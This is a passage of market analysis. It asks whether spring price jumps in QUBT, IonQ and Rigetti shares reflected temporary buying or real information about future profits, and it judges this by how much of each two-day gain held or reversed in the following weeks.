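The fall from $9.40 to $6.43 is a change of −38% in logarithmic terms, or a little under 0.6 standard deviations. The shortfall would be somewhat larger after adjusting for the rise in the wider market, but a share this volatile often moves that far in six months, whether or not its starting price was sensible.

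The awards are another reason not to judge news by whether a share keeps its gain. Rigetti stood at $16.88 before the May reports and was back below that by August 20, even though $100 million from the government had value. IonQ was still above its April 15 close in late September, but that did not prove that Ising had been worth a 45% rise.

A quick reversal would have been better evidence of temporary buying. Short sellers, options dealers and leveraged funds stop buying once they have adjusted their positions. Other investors then have a reason to sell to the last buyers, and the price should drift back within days or a few weeks. A rise based on information about future profits need not reverse in this way. For QUBT, a return to $7.27 within five sessions of April 15 would have been a fall of nearly two standard deviations. Without bad news to explain it, such a fall would have strongly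 suggested temporary buying. QUBT's jump on May 12 came close to this pattern.

The April gains mostly held. *QUBT Historical Data* lists the share at $9.86 five sessions after April 15, higher than at the end of the two-day rise. It fell to $8.28 on April 29, when a little under half the gain was left, and recovered to $9.60 by May 8, the last close before the day it reported results. IonQ's lowest close that spring after the rally was $42.11 on April 29, when it still had more than 90% of its two-day rise.

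Rigetti, the exception, had lost more than 60% of its two-day rise by April 24. By May 19, two days before the news of the awards, its shares were at $15.96, with about a fifth of the rise left. That looks more as though the buying stopped, although a 16% fall in 24 sessions is not unusual for Rigetti. Its machines were also better suited to Ising than QUBT's, so if investors had been buying because of the technology, Rigetti should have been the one to hold its gain.
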